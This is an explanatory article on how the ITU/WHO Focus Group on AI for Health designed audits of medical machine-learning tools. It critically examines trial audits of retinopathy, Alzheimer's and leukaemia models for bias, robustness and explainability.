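# Algorithm auditing in the ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health

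## What the Focus Group meant by an audit

The Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) was an international expert group that worked on how to assess medical software that uses machine learning, meaning software that learns its task from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Two United Nations agencies ran it: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets standards for communications technology, and the World Health Organization (WHO). An ITU study group founded it at a meeting in Ljubljana in July 2018, and it closed on 30 September 2023. Participation was free and open to anyone. According to the final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, seven working groups wrote general guidance, 24 topic groups worked on particular health problems such as malaria or eye disease, and the Focus Group produced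 36 guidance documents. It called these documents deliverables and numbered most of them (DEL1, DEL2.2 and so on).

One of the seven working groups, DAISAM, dealt with "data and AI solution assessment methods". Luis Oala, a machine learning researcher at Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, chaired it while it was drafting the audit procedure. ITU lists Pat Baird of Philips as its final chair and Oala, by then at the Swiss company Dotphoton, as vice-chair.

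The founders had started with a different idea, a benchmark, which Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel (2018) proposed in *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Developers would submit their models to an online platform, which would run them on secret test data managed by the Focus Group and report the results as a leaderboard or a pass/fail score. Nobody would have to disclose an algorithm. But the benchmark was already meant to measure robustness, absence of bias and explainability as well as accuracy, and those are hard to combine into a single ranking.

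By 2020 there was plenty of written guidance on such qualities but little sign that anyone was using it. In *ML4H Auditing*, Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) listed reporting standards for clinical trials of AI, papers from medical device regulators, and free software for measuring bias or robustness. (ML4H is short for "machine learning for health", and an ML4H tool is any product or model of that kind.) They knew of no case in which anyone had applied an ML4H quality guideline to existing tools, and they called this the "paper-to-practice gap". They responded with trial audits, running the draft procedure on real models to see where the procedure and the models fail.

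### The 2021 editorial

A year later, the team set out its general idea of an audit in *Machine Learning for Health* (Oala, Murchison and colleagues, 2021), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Systems* that is also a call for papers for a special issue. It reports no experiment, so it is good evidence of what the team intended but doesn't show that audits work. Its 39 authors came from universities, hospitals, WHO, Norway's Office of the Auditor General, and manufacturers such as Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Bayer, so several of them worked for companies whose products such an audit would examine.

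They argue that machine learning needs a special kind of audit because it fails in ways that existing approval processes may not account for. A change to an image that would not sway a human expert can flip a model's output. A model may reach the right answer in a way no clinician would accept, or assign too much or too little confidence to it. Performance measured in the laboratory often does not hold up on the more varied inputs of ordinary use.

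The Focus Group defines an audit as a detailed assessment of a machine learning for health (ML4H) tool at one or more stages of its life cycle: planning, development, validation, and deployment with monitoring. Auditors can use it to anticipate problems, monitor a tool in operation or review what it did. The audit should produce a comprehensive standardized report on the tool's strengths and limitations. The definition sets no pass mark, and the Focus Group acknowledges that protocols are still needed to turn audit findings into improvements.

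Oala and colleagues picture an independent body, "for example appointed by a government", carrying out the audit. They add that manufacturers and researchers can use the same methods for internal quality control. In either case, the audit team needs expertise in three dimensions.

Technical validation tests the data and the model for failure modes. One check is whether the error rate holds steady when the images come from a different make of camera or scanner. This check requires a record of which device took each image, and according to the paper, that information is often missing.

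In a clinical evaluation, an auditor assesses whether the tool is safe and useful in patient care. The auditor might compare the people in the training and test data with the people the tool is meant for, because a model can score well on accuracy even if it learned from the wrong population.

Regulatory assessment checks the tool and its maker against laws, standards and official guidance. A typical check is whether the manufacturer has a documented risk management plan for the specific product, in line with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management.

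### The checklist

The main instrument for the regulatory dimension is DEL2.2, which the Focus Group issued in September 2022 as ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning*. It has no legal force. Oala was one of its four editors. The editors collected laws, standards and guidelines, interviewed experts, extracted the requirements and arranged them in tables that run from quality management through data collection and model training to withdrawing a product from use. Each row gives a requirement, the items an auditor should check, examples or comments, and the regulations or standards the requirement is based on.

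Under row USE-3, for example, the manufacturer should specify the target patients by age, sex, indications and other illnesses. According to the comment beside it, if a product is for diagnosis in white women, nobody needs to know how it performs in black men, though the manufacturer may have to warn users to restrict it to white women. Under MD_PRP-3, the manufacturer should explain how it keeps its developers away from the test data. DAT_CL-6 calls for an analysis of "label leakage", where something incidental in the data reveals the answer. A model can learn to recognise a hospital if every severe case comes from there, or a ruler if one appears in the photographs of skin cancer.

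The editors also say that a good checklist item should cover one thing only, take seconds or at most a few minutes to check, have a yes or no answer, name the evidence required, make sense to a non-expert and match the requirement it is meant to prove. These rules suit an auditor with little time, but they also lead to items that check paperwork. A great many begin "There is a", followed by a plan, a policy or a justification. A yes on label leakage shows that the manufacturer has analysed the problem, but judging the quality of that analysis takes longer than a few minutes. The editors warn that the checklist cannot replace trained people.

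A three-point scale is supposed to show which requirements come first when time is short. High importance means that failure would probably cause "serious patient harm" or a major breach in an inspection; intermediate means "severe patient harm" or a minor breach. It is not obvious how an auditor would tell serious from severe harm. ITU leaves manufacturers to assign the scores by consensus before they submit the table to regulators or auditors, which gives the audited party some say over what counts as urgent.

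### Four steps from model to report card

DEL2.2 is one of many documents, and the four-step procedure that Oala and colleagues tried out in 2020 uses about a dozen of them.

1. Transmit. The use case owner, the team that developed the model, hands over the model and the data for testing it. The DEL5 series covers this stage, with guidance on how to acquire, annotate, specify, handle and share health data.

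2. Understand. Test engineers, the members of the audit team who run the technical tests, work out what the model is for and where its data came from. They have a description of the health problem from the relevant topic group (the DEL10 series) and a model questionnaire, document J-038, which the developers fill in.

3. Audit. The test engineers run their tests and discuss the findings with the use case owner. DEL7.3 is their technical manual. It covers bias, interpretability (what in the input drove the model's decision) and robustness (whether performance survives distorted inputs). DEL1 on ethics, DEL2.2 on regulation and DEL7.4 on clinical evaluation supply the wider criteria.

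4. Report. The test engineers enter the results in a standard template, J-048, and produce a report card.

The questionnaire has seven sections: basic information, intended use, development data, legal aspects, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics, and caveats and recommendations. The team adapted the questions from earlier proposals for documenting datasets and models. Developers needed between half an hour and two hours to complete it. Engineers mainly use it to compare what a model is supposed to do with what it actually outputs, which requires no computing. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to report on their own models.

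The report card combines those answers with the test results and interview findings. It has one sheet for the data (which device was used, where and when the data were collected, what the team excluded), one for the model (type, version, target users, performance) and one for summary findings such as benefits, harms, weaknesses and how far the results should carry over to other settings. The intended readers include people outside the audit, who can use the common format to compare tools.

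### Two error rates

Most of the numbers on a report card come from a held-out test set, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers set aside and never used to build the model. A model can do very well on its training cases just by learning their peculiarities, so only unseen cases give a fair estimate. Under the 2018 founding plan, the Focus Group itself would have kept the test data secret, but the trial audits had no such secret set. The developers of a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, supplied their own held-out set, so the auditors relied on their word that it had not been used in training. The developers of an Alzheimer's model had not kept a held-out set, so the auditors retrained the model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

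For diagnostic tools, Oala and colleagues paid most attention to two error rates, because both concern the patients whose disease the model misses. An invented test set of 100 people shows how these rates work.

| | Model output: disease | Model output: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the disease whom the model classifies as healthy. Here it is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of people classified as healthy who have the disease, here 4 out of 76, or about 5%. The same four people are in both numerators. The FNR matters to a health service that wants to know how many cases the model misses, while the FOR matters to a patient who has just received an all-clear.

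A change in the mix of patients can change the FOR without changing the FNR. Suppose half of the 100 people had the disease, and the model still missed 20% of the sick and wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy. It would miss 10 people and correctly clear 45. The FNR would still be 20%, but the FOR would rise to 10 out of 55, or 18%. So an FOR from a test set with an artificially high share of sick patients does not apply to a clinic where the disease is rare, and two groups of patients can have different FORs merely because the disease is more common in one of them.

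### Independent auditors or shared audits

The four steps involve the use case owner and the test engineers, but not the hospital that will use the tool. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), published five months after the editorial, sets out a scheme that gives the hospital a large role. It treats auditing as a joint duty of developers and users, where users are the clinicians and health services that deploy a tool. Xiaoxuan Liu, the paper's first author, had also signed the editorial.

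Their argument is based on what developers and hospitals can each change. A developer can retrain the model, move the threshold at which it reports disease, or narrow its official purpose. A hospital can do none of that, but it can add a human check, stop using the tool for certain patients, or switch it off. Developers also know the training data, while hospitals know their own scanners, patients and routines. The auditors first define the tool's intended use and its intended effect on care, then map both the AI system and the clinical task around it. They rank the foreseeable failures by severity, likelihood and, where it applies, how easily staff would notice them, and then test for the highest-ranked ones.

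One audit examined a hip fracture detector with an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditor went through the errors one by one and noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then had all such cases in the data labelled and found an error rate of 50% among them. A comparison by age and sex would probably have missed this, since nobody had recorded bone abnormality as a category beforehand. The auditor needed clinical knowledge to see the pattern, and clinical staff would be needed to carry out one remedy under consideration, which was to exclude deformed hips from the tool's intended use.

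An independent auditor has other advantages. A government-appointed body is neither selling the tool nor defending a decision to buy it, and it can compare competing tools by running the same tests on each. A regulator could act on its report more readily than on one that the seller and the buyer wrote together. But an outside auditor sees only the data the developer chooses to send, cannot alter the model or the ward, and may be gone by the time either changes. Audits that the seller and buyer share are closer to where harm happens and easier to repeat, though both parties have reasons to want a good result, and findings from one hospital may not hold in the next.

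Audits also demand a lot from hospitals. Liu and colleagues leave open who should conduct them, because the work needs computational and clinical skills that standard medical training does not teach together. They argue that auditors get most of the benefit of having a model's code if they can run new cases through the model and see the outputs, and that a good description of the training data can usually replace the data.

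In practice the contrast is less sharp than the editorial's independent body suggests, since the 2020 trial audits relied on regular exchange with the developers. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite both the 2020 paper and Liu's as examples of deliberate collaboration. They screened 4,259 documents from searches in late 2024 and kept 58 on AI audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself. About two-thirds of the 58 describe joint audits, in which the reviewers found that it tends to stay unclear who "the auditor" is and who answers for the outcome. A similar share propose a method without applying an existing one, so the gap between paper and practice seen in 2020 had not closed.

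Both kinds of auditor face the limit that a model can pass every test on its own and still fail once it is used with other systems or people. Davis and colleagues' examples include patient records that pick up formatting errors on their way into a diagnostic model, and physicians who use a tool's recommendations in triage in ways its makers did not plan for. Liu's mapping of the clinical task is a way to look for the second kind of fault. The Focus Group's technical tests, which run on a batch of files from the developer, would catch neither. Oala and colleagues accepted part of this. They said their tests did not amount to clinical validation, which requires clinical studies, and thought audits might do best to stick to problems specific to machine learning and leave the rest to established clinical assessment. The formatting fault does not fit neatly into either category. DEL2.2 comes closest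 to covering it by requiring the manufacturer to list the product's data interfaces and formats, but an auditor can tick that item without seeing the tool run in a hospital.

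## The audit of a diabetic retinopathy model

A detector of diabetic retinopathy has the fullest published record of the three models in the 2020 trial audits. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Early treatment can delay or prevent blindness, so health services photograph the retina with a fundus camera and have a trained person grade the picture. Automatic grading is attractive in India, which has over 72 million people with diabetes and only about 15,000 ophthalmologists, according to ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for ophthalmology (TG-Ophthalmo)* (2023).

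Xtend.AI, a company based in the United States and India, developed the model. Its chief executive, Arun Shroff, led the Focus Group's topic group on eye disease and is a co-author of the audit paper. The model is a ResNet-101, a standard image-recognition network. Oala and colleagues report that it was trained on 82,010 retinal photographs from patients screened in India. Each photograph had one of six labels: non-gradable (too poor to judge), normal, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). To get a yes-or-no model, the developers merged normal and mild into "no retinopathy" and counted the higher grades as retinopathy.

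The test set had 848 images, of which 424 showed disease. The model was right on 89.5% of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it caught, was 89.2%, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it cleared, was 89.9%. These rates correspond to 46 missed cases and 43 false alarms.

The audit had no pass mark, but ITU cites Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which calls for at least 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in a screening test for retinopathy. The model meets the sensitivity standard but not the specificity standard. Specificity is especially important in screening because most people screened are healthy. If one in ten had the disease, instead of one in two as in the test set, the model would flag about 180 of every 1,000 people, and half of those people would not have it.

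### What the questionnaire exposed

The developers wrote in the questionnaire that they wanted to find out whether AI can detect retinopathy at an early stage, to assist in primary care. They had put the same aim in the title of a proposal to the Focus Group in January 2019, *Using AI for early detection of Diabetic Retinopathy to prevent vision loss*. The auditors objected that a model that only separates normal from diseased eyes does not detect disease early.

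This objection is stronger because the developers merged mild disease into the "no retinopathy" grade, which trained the model to classify the earliest stage as disease-free. On the international grading scale, mild means that the only visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A model for early detection would have to identify patients with these signs.

The model is better suited to screening for "referable" retinopathy, meaning disease that warrants a visit to a specialist, which the paper's appendix describes as the original goal. ITU sets the threshold for referral at moderate disease. However, ITU also counts diabetic macular oedema as referable. This swelling at the centre of the retina can occur at any grade of retinopathy, or without it, and none of the six labels covers it.

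The auditors also could not tell whether the photographs came from hospitals, routine check-ups or diabetes clinics, or how many ophthalmologists had labelled them. The developers reported that they had validated the model on outside data, but did not name the source. They also reported that it performed comparably to a clinician, but gave no details of the comparison.

There was also no record of which camera each site used. The auditors asked for one because a model can learn the traces that a camera leaves in an image instead of the disease. The blank form, ITU's *WG-DAISAM Metrics and measures paper questionnaire* (2020), required the place of collection and the type of instrument. The finished report card lists these as "Chennai, India" and "Fundus camera", which satisfies the form but doesn't help an auditor look for a camera effect.

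### Error rates by group

For the bias test, the auditors used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit from the University of Chicago. It calculates a disparity by dividing an error rate for one group by the same rate for a reference group. A disparity of 1 means the rates are equal, and a disparity of 2 means the group's rate is twice the reference group's. The auditors used the largest group in each comparison as the reference and focused on the two rates for missed disease, FNR and FOR.

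Aequitas classified a disparity as fair if it lay between 0.8 and 1.25. This range comes from the "80% rule", under which neither group's rate may be less than 80% of the other's (1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8). Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) present 0.8 in *Aequitas* as an example setting that users can change. They designed the toolkit for public policy, where a model might select people for housing assistance or for an inspection, and the rule is not specific to medicine. Their advice to watch the false negative rate (FNR) and false omission rate (FOR) when the intervention helps people also applies to screening.

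The rule also does not account for group size. Oala and colleagues published rates but not counts, so the counts in the following table are whole numbers calculated to reproduce those rates. The group sizes and disparities are as published.

| Group | People | Diseased people the model missed | All-clears that were wrong | FNR disparity | FOR disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–59 (reference) | 322 | 13 of 166 | 13 of 156 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
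| Aged 70 and over | 36 | 4 of 23 | 4 of 14 | 2.22 | 3.43 |
| 0 years of diabetes (reference) | 538 | 26 of 266 | 26 of 273 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11–19 years of diabetes | 97 | 5 of 73 | 5 of 25 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| 30 or more years of diabetes | 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The most alarming figure is for the over-70s, but it comes from only four errors among 14 all-clears. Their false omission rate (FOR) is 0.29, against 0.08 for people in their fifties, which gives the disparity of 3.43. On these figures, a patient over 70 with an all-clear would seem to be more than three times as likely to have the disease as one in their fifties.

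The paper gives it a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.43. That interval matches the usual formula for a sample of 36, the whole age group, but only the 14 people given an all-clear can contribute to the FOR. With a sample of 14, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.52 and includes the reference group's 0.08. The model may well be worse for older people, but these data can't establish that. Oala and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data could explain the gap. They call for further analysis and recommend reweighting, which gives small groups more influence during training. Reweighting might improve the model, but a reliable measurement would still require more older people in the test set.

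The six people who had had diabetes for 30 years or more were at the other extreme. The model made no mistakes on them, so both disparities are zero, which is outside the band and therefore counts as unfair under the rule. Only one of the six received a negative result, so the group's FOR depends on that result alone.

For people with 11 to 19 years of diabetes, the results fall outside the band in both directions. The model misses a smaller share of retinopathy cases than in the reference group, but its negative results are wrong twice as often, which gives a high false omission rate (FOR). Three quarters of these people have retinopathy, compared with about half of the reference group. This difference explains the high FOR, which is not evidence that the model performs badly on their photographs.

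All the comparisons by duration use the 538 people with zero years of diabetes on record as the reference group. The auditors noted that they did not know these people's true diabetes status. By calculation, about half of them had retinopathy of at least moderate grade, a complication that usually takes years of diabetes to develop, so for many of them zero probably meant "not known" or "not yet diagnosed".

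The evidence for a difference between men and women is stronger. About 33 of 240 all-clears for men were wrong, compared with 13 of 185 for women. Men were the reference because they were the larger group, so the FOR disparity outside the band, 0.52, was assigned to women, although the model works better for them. With women as the reference, the men's disparity would be about 1.9. The auditors reported the higher rates for men but did not investigate the cause.

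### Distorted images

A photograph taken in a busy clinic may come out blurred, dark or grainy. To measure how much this affects the model, the auditors distorted the test images on purpose. They took the distortions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a benchmark for models that recognise everyday objects. They applied 16 distortions at three levels of severity, which they numbered 0, 2 and 4, to 843 images. (The original scale runs from 1 to 5, and the audit paper doesn't explain what 0 means. It is not the undistorted image, because one distortion produced six wrong outputs at that level.)

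The audit's score for each distortion is the corruption error. A reader could take the printed formula to subtract the model's error rate on clean images once from the sum of the three distorted error rates, but the tabulated results fit only if the subtraction happens at each of the three levels. The score then simplifies to:

corruption error = 1 − (clean error ÷ mean distorted error)

A score of 0 means that the distortion made no difference. At 0.5 the error rate has doubled, and at 0.75 it has quadrupled.

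The clean error in this test was 22.32%. Elastic transform, which slightly stretches and squeezes parts of the image, raised it to an average of 24.17%. The corruption error is 1 minus the ratio of the clean error to this average, or 1 − 0.923 = 0.077. Brightness raised the error to an average of 49.45%, for a corruption error of 0.5485. The table shows selected results, with the mean errors calculated from the published sums.

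| Distortion | Mean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Elastic transform | 24% | 0.0765 |
| Pixelation | 36% | 0.3741 |
| Brightness | 49% | 0.5485 |
| Motion blur | 51% | 0.5633 |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 0.6371 |
| JPEG compression | 82% | 0.7292 |
| Contrast | 89% | 0.7484 |
| Frost | 99% | 0.7741 |

Oala and colleagues write that the results indicate "high robustness" to brightness, pixelation and motion blur, but this is true only in comparison with the rest of the list. The model gets half of its images wrong after a change in brightness, which is not robust enough to reassure a clinic. The developers had even varied brightness and contrast in the training images to prepare the model for such changes.

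The formula gives similar scores to severe failures even when their mean errors differ widely. The mean error cannot exceed 100%, so this model's score cannot exceed 1 − 0.2232, or 0.777. The mean errors for JPEG compression and frost differ by 17 percentage points, but their scores differ by less than 0.05.

The score is even less suited to comparing models, because its highest possible value depends on each model's error rate on clean images. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of clean images and 20% of distorted ones, and another is wrong on 40% and 60%. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.33. The second model's lower score makes it appear far more robust, though it makes three times as many mistakes on distorted images.

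Hendrycks and Dietterich had avoided this by dividing each model's errors by those of a fixed baseline, an older network called AlexNet. All models then share a denominator, so a distortion that is hard for all of them does not count unduly against any. They also defined a relative version that first subtracts the clean error from both the model's errors and the baseline's. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists both as basic metrics. The auditors explained that they had a single black-box model and only test data, so they divided by the model's own errors. They still called the result "corruption error", but it is a different quantity, so its average here, 0.6336, cannot be compared with published scores from the original benchmark.

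The clean error of 22.32% is also more than double the 10.5% implied by the model's 89.5% accuracy. The paper does not explain the difference. The robustness test may have counted "non-gradable" outputs as errors, while the accuracy calculation may have treated them differently. The 99% error rate under frost is consistent with this. Half of the test images show disease, so a model that always gave the same yes-or-no answer would be wrong about 50% of the time. An error rate of 99% is hard to reach unless the model often gives a third answer.

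When the model rejects a ruined photograph, the operator can take another, but when it wrongly gives the all-clear, a sick patient is sent home. The published scores do not distinguish between these outcomes. They also depend heavily on the error rate for clean images. Using 10.5% for that rate in the formula, with the same results on distorted images, would raise the brightness score from 0.55 to 0.79.

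The developers pointed out that the fog, frost and extreme contrast or brightness used in the test do not normally occur in retinal photographs, and that an expert would also fail on some of the distorted images. Blur is realistic, since the camera may move or be out of focus, and noise can resemble dust on the camera. The three kinds of blur produced mean errors between 51% and 62%, which is probably the most useful warning in the test. JPEG compression is also plausible, and Oala and colleagues singled it out in their December 2020 talk because the model's wrong answers on compressed images tended to have high confidence.

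### Noisy explanation masks

The auditors also tried to identify which parts of a photograph led the model to report disease. They used Meaningful Perturbation, a method that looks for a small, smooth patch of the image whose removal lowers the model's disease score as much as possible. It starts from a coarse grid of 15 by 15 cells, then repeatedly blacks out parts of the image, checks the score and adjusts the mask. If the model relies on a particular haemorrhage, the mask should end up covering it.

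The masks did not mark anything recognisable. Oala and colleagues show four examples, which they describe as so noisy that the model does not seem to focus on relevant elements "such as arteries". Two other explanation methods also gave noisy results, so the first method alone is less likely to be at fault. The auditors had planned to cluster the explanations and look for typical mistakes, but the noise made this impossible, so they referred the matter to the developers.

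It is hard to say how bad this is. Arteries are an odd standard, since the signs that ITU lists for human graders include microaneurysms, haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Some of these are much smaller than a cell of the grid, so a coarse mask might miss them even if the model used them. The model gets about nine in ten test images right, so it is using something that correlates with disease. That could be lesions or traces of a particular camera, and the auditors could not check which because they had no record of the cameras.

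### The report card

A clinician learns from the finished report card that the model is an assistive tool for screening and not a replacement for a professional diagnosis. The training photographs came only from Indian-made cameras, so the model may need retraining for use elsewhere. Between 10% and 20% of images are typically non-gradable, and the developers removed them with a separate model before training.

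Eight entries in the summary, including benefits, harms, side effects and response time, contain only "TBD" (to be determined). The entry for risks is "Considered but unknown", which is close to the wording the questionnaire suggested for developers who could not identify any. Under safety implications, the card lists secure servers and encrypted web access, which protect data but have no bearing on missed diagnoses.

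The card repeats several of the developers' claims that the audit had cast doubt on. It describes the model as a tool for early detection and its performance as comparable to a clinician's. It states that relevant subgroups "were represented in the evaluation dataset" but doesn't mention that one of them consisted of six people. It names ophthalmologists as the intended users in one place but refers to primary care in another. Avoiding missed cases is supposed to take priority over avoiding false alarms, but the test produced nearly equal numbers of each. The developers could have reduced missed cases by lowering the threshold at which the model reports disease.

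The card is meant for people outside the audit, but it leaves out most of what the auditors found. The error rates by group, the results on distorted images and the noisy masks appear only in the paper and its appendices.

The card also gives two dataset sizes, 82,010 images in one entry and a "total dataset size" of 4,240 in another, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. Perhaps the developers used the smaller set for a later stage of training, but neither the card nor the paper explains the difference. Twenty per cent of 4,240 is 848, the size of the test set that the auditors received as held-out data. The card's performance figures, labelled as validation results, are also nearly the same as the auditors' results, with accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all at 0.90.

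Developers normally use validation data to compare versions of a model and decide when to stop training, and according to the card, Xtend.AI tracked the model's validation results during training. If the two sets of 848 are the same, the developers had already tuned the model with the auditors' test images, and the 89.5% is probably somewhat too high. The matching sizes do not prove that the sets are the same, but a list of the image files in each would have settled the question.

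## Audits with missing information: Alzheimer's, leukaemia and three commercial tools

A group of neuroscientists in Switzerland developed the Alzheimer's model. They had no held-out test set to provide, and their questionnaire had a large gap.

The audited Alzheimer's model predicts whether an older person has the disease from fourteen brain measurements, plus age and gender. Separate software takes the measurements from an MRI scan. It sorts the scan into grey matter, white matter and fluid, fits an atlas of 134 brain regions to it and measures the grey matter in each region. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

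The developers wanted to give clinicians the probability that a patient was normal, had Alzheimer's, or had mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia). The model they submitted handles only normal and Alzheimer's. Oala and colleagues report that the developers dropped 1,472 of the 2,254 people (65%) in the two research collections behind it, ADNI and EDSD, because their status was mild cognitive impairment or "other". The developers did not mention this in the questionnaire, although ITU's form has a mandatory question on whether they excluded any records and why.

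The omission matters because doctors presumably need the most help with the doubtful cases. Telling clearly healthy people from clearly ill ones is easier, and in a memory clinic this model would misclassify every patient with mild impairment as either healthy or ill. The developers said they were working on a version that included the middle group, but that adding it significantly reduced performance. As with the retinopathy model, the auditors objected that a two-way classifier does not fulfil the stated purpose.

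### A retrained model

To get a fair test, the auditors trained a new copy of the model on 586 of the remaining 782 people and tested it on the other 196. So the results apply more to the developers' method than to their product. The developers had also trained their model on data from patients at three European hospitals. They could not share this data for data protection reasons, and the auditors' copy was trained without it. The auditors asked for test results on the hospital data.

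The copy classified 80.6% of the 196 people correctly. By calculation, it missed 19 of 91 Alzheimer's patients and wrongly flagged 19 of 105 healthy people. Some of these apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels, since the diagnoses came from clinical assessments that the auditors said might be subjective.

The false negative rate (FNR) was 0.31 for people from EDSD and 0.15 for people from ADNI. This disparity of 2.05 was well outside the range the audit counted as fair. The counts in this table are whole numbers calculated to fit the published rates.

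| Source | People | Alzheimer's cases missed | FNR | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 129 | 9 of 59 | 0.15 | 17 of 70 |
| EDSD | 67 | 10 of 32 | 0.31 | 2 of 35 |

The model misses more patients in EDSD, but it raises far fewer false alarms there, and its overall error rate is about the same in both collections (20% in ADNI, 18% in EDSD). It seems to lean towards "healthy" in EDSD and towards "Alzheimer's" in ADNI. This could happen if different scanners made brain volumes appear slightly larger in EDSD, or if the EDSD patients were at an earlier stage of the disease. In the first case, a separate threshold for each source might fix most of the problem. The paper's appendix lists precision, the share of "Alzheimer's" verdicts that were right, as 0.75 for ADNI and 0.91 for EDSD, but the main text mentions only the higher rates of missed disease in EDSD and does not discuss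 the cause.

The paper also reports an FNR of 0.50 for people in their fifties, but this group had only seven people. Four had Alzheimer's, and the model missed two of them. The published 95% interval, 0.13 to 0.87, again uses all seven as the sample, although only the four with Alzheimer's count towards an FNR. With those four, the same formula gives 0.01 to 0.99, almost the entire possible range. The auditors had a medical reason to examine this group separately, because Alzheimer's occasionally starts early and nobody knew whether the model could detect that form.

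The explanations were more useful than they had been for the retinopathy model. The auditors used SHAP, which splits a prediction into a contribution from each input, and Anchors, which looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the output. They grouped the results and examined 40 representative cases. Every rule included the left or right entorhinal area, a region involved in memory that tends to shrink early in Alzheimer's, so the model was relying on a medically sensible feature. The rules also suggest why it misses people. For one missed patient in their fifties, the rule was that the model predicts "healthy" if both entorhinal areas exceed a certain volume and one other region stays below a limit. A patient whose entorhinal area has not yet shrunk will therefore probably be classified as healthy.

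SHAP also showed that being in one's fifties pushed the model's prediction towards Alzheimer's, even though the risk rises with age. The auditors suggested a constraint to stop the model from treating a lower age as a sign of disease.

### Noise in the volumes

The auditors had the brain volumes but not the scans, so they tested robustness by adding random noise to the volumes. They wrote that the distortions should be applied to the images instead.

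If a patient moves in the scanner, the boundary between grey and white matter blurs, and the software may misjudge it across the whole brain, making many volumes wrong in the same direction. The software may also fit the atlas badly and assign tissue to the wrong region. Adding random noise to the finished measurements reproduces neither fault. The auditors also cut off any value outside the range in the test set, which removes the worst measurement failures. They set the noise at multiples of the normal spread between people (0.2, 0.5 and 1 for two of the three noise types), without knowing which multiple corresponds to a real change of scanner. The test therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to bad inputs, but not how often a poor scan would produce them.

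The Alzheimer's model is fairly sensitive to noise. At the lowest noise level, two types of noise changed accuracy by only one percentage point, but higher levels lowered it by at least nine. Averaged over three levels, ordinary (Gaussian) noise on the brain volumes raised the error rate from 19% to 30%, and log-normal noise, which is lopsided, raised it to 45%.

The summary score, mean corruption error, does not show this. It was 0.18 for this model and 0.63 for the retinopathy model. But the 0.18 is an average over eight distortions, five of which changed only age or gender, which barely affect the output. The average for the other three, which changed brain volumes, is 0.43.

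### Seventy-three blood cells

The third model, from a team in Munich, is meant to help laboratory staff diagnose acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Staff sort white blood cells by type under a microscope, mostly by hand, with at least 200 cells for a bone marrow sample. The model sorts pictures of single cells into 15 types. The developers had 18,365 pictures from 100 patients and 100 people without a malignancy, all from one hospital, and had not yet validated the model on outside data.

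The images came without any patient information, so the auditors could not test for bias. The paper nevertheless repeats the claim that nothing suggests sensitive demographic variables influenced performance, although there could be no such evidence without data on those variables. The developers did report that the model performed better on cell types with more images, with sensitivity and precision above 0.9 for those with more than 400.

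Heat maps of two misclassified white blood cells showed the model responding to the nucleus and body of each cell rather than to the red cells around it. This makes it less likely that the model used the surrounding red cells as a shortcut, but it does not explain why the model misclassified the two cells.

The auditors tested robustness on 73 pictures, about five per cell type. The model classified 53 of them correctly before distortion. The table shows some of the 16 distortions, with mean errors calculated from the published sums.

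| Distortion | Mean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | – |
| Elastic transform | 26% | −0.07 |
| Pixelation | 29% | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | 31% | 0.12 |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 0.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 73% | 0.63 |
| Brightness | 89% | 0.69 |
| Fog | 96% | 0.71 |

The appendix to Oala and colleagues' paper contradicts the main text's claim that the classifier was robust against most of the distortions. Ten of the 16 corruption errors exceed 0.6, which for this model means that it got more than two thirds of the pictures wrong. After talking to the developers, the auditors set aside five distortions (contrast, fog, frost, motion blur and saturation) as not matching real conditions, but six of the remaining eleven errors are still above 0.6.

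The most worrying and strangest result came from changing the brightness, one of three distortions that the auditors considered most plausible in practice. It cut the number of correct answers from 53 to 8 and raised the model's confidence in its wrong ones. But the count was 8 at all three levels of severity, although a stronger change should do more damage than a weak one. The paper does not explain this. Pixelation left 52 correct at every level and JPEG compression 50, 50 and 51, so perhaps the severity setting had little effect in these tests, or the processing spoiled the pictures in some way unrelated to brightness. The appendix concludes that the model is susceptible to variations in brightness, which may be true, but someone would have to rerun the test before a laboratory could rely on that conclusion.

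### What the team learned

The questionnaire took the developers two hours at most, and they said that filling it in helped them look critically at their own work. This makes it worthwhile, even though the Alzheimer's case shows that mandatory questions can go unanswered.

Software caused the auditors more trouble than paperwork did. The leukaemia model ran on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that was incompatible with newer explanation tools, so the auditors could use only one explanation method. Large test sets could overwhelm the available computers. In interviews, the developers said that heat maps can reveal a model's undesired behaviour but only partly explain its mistakes.

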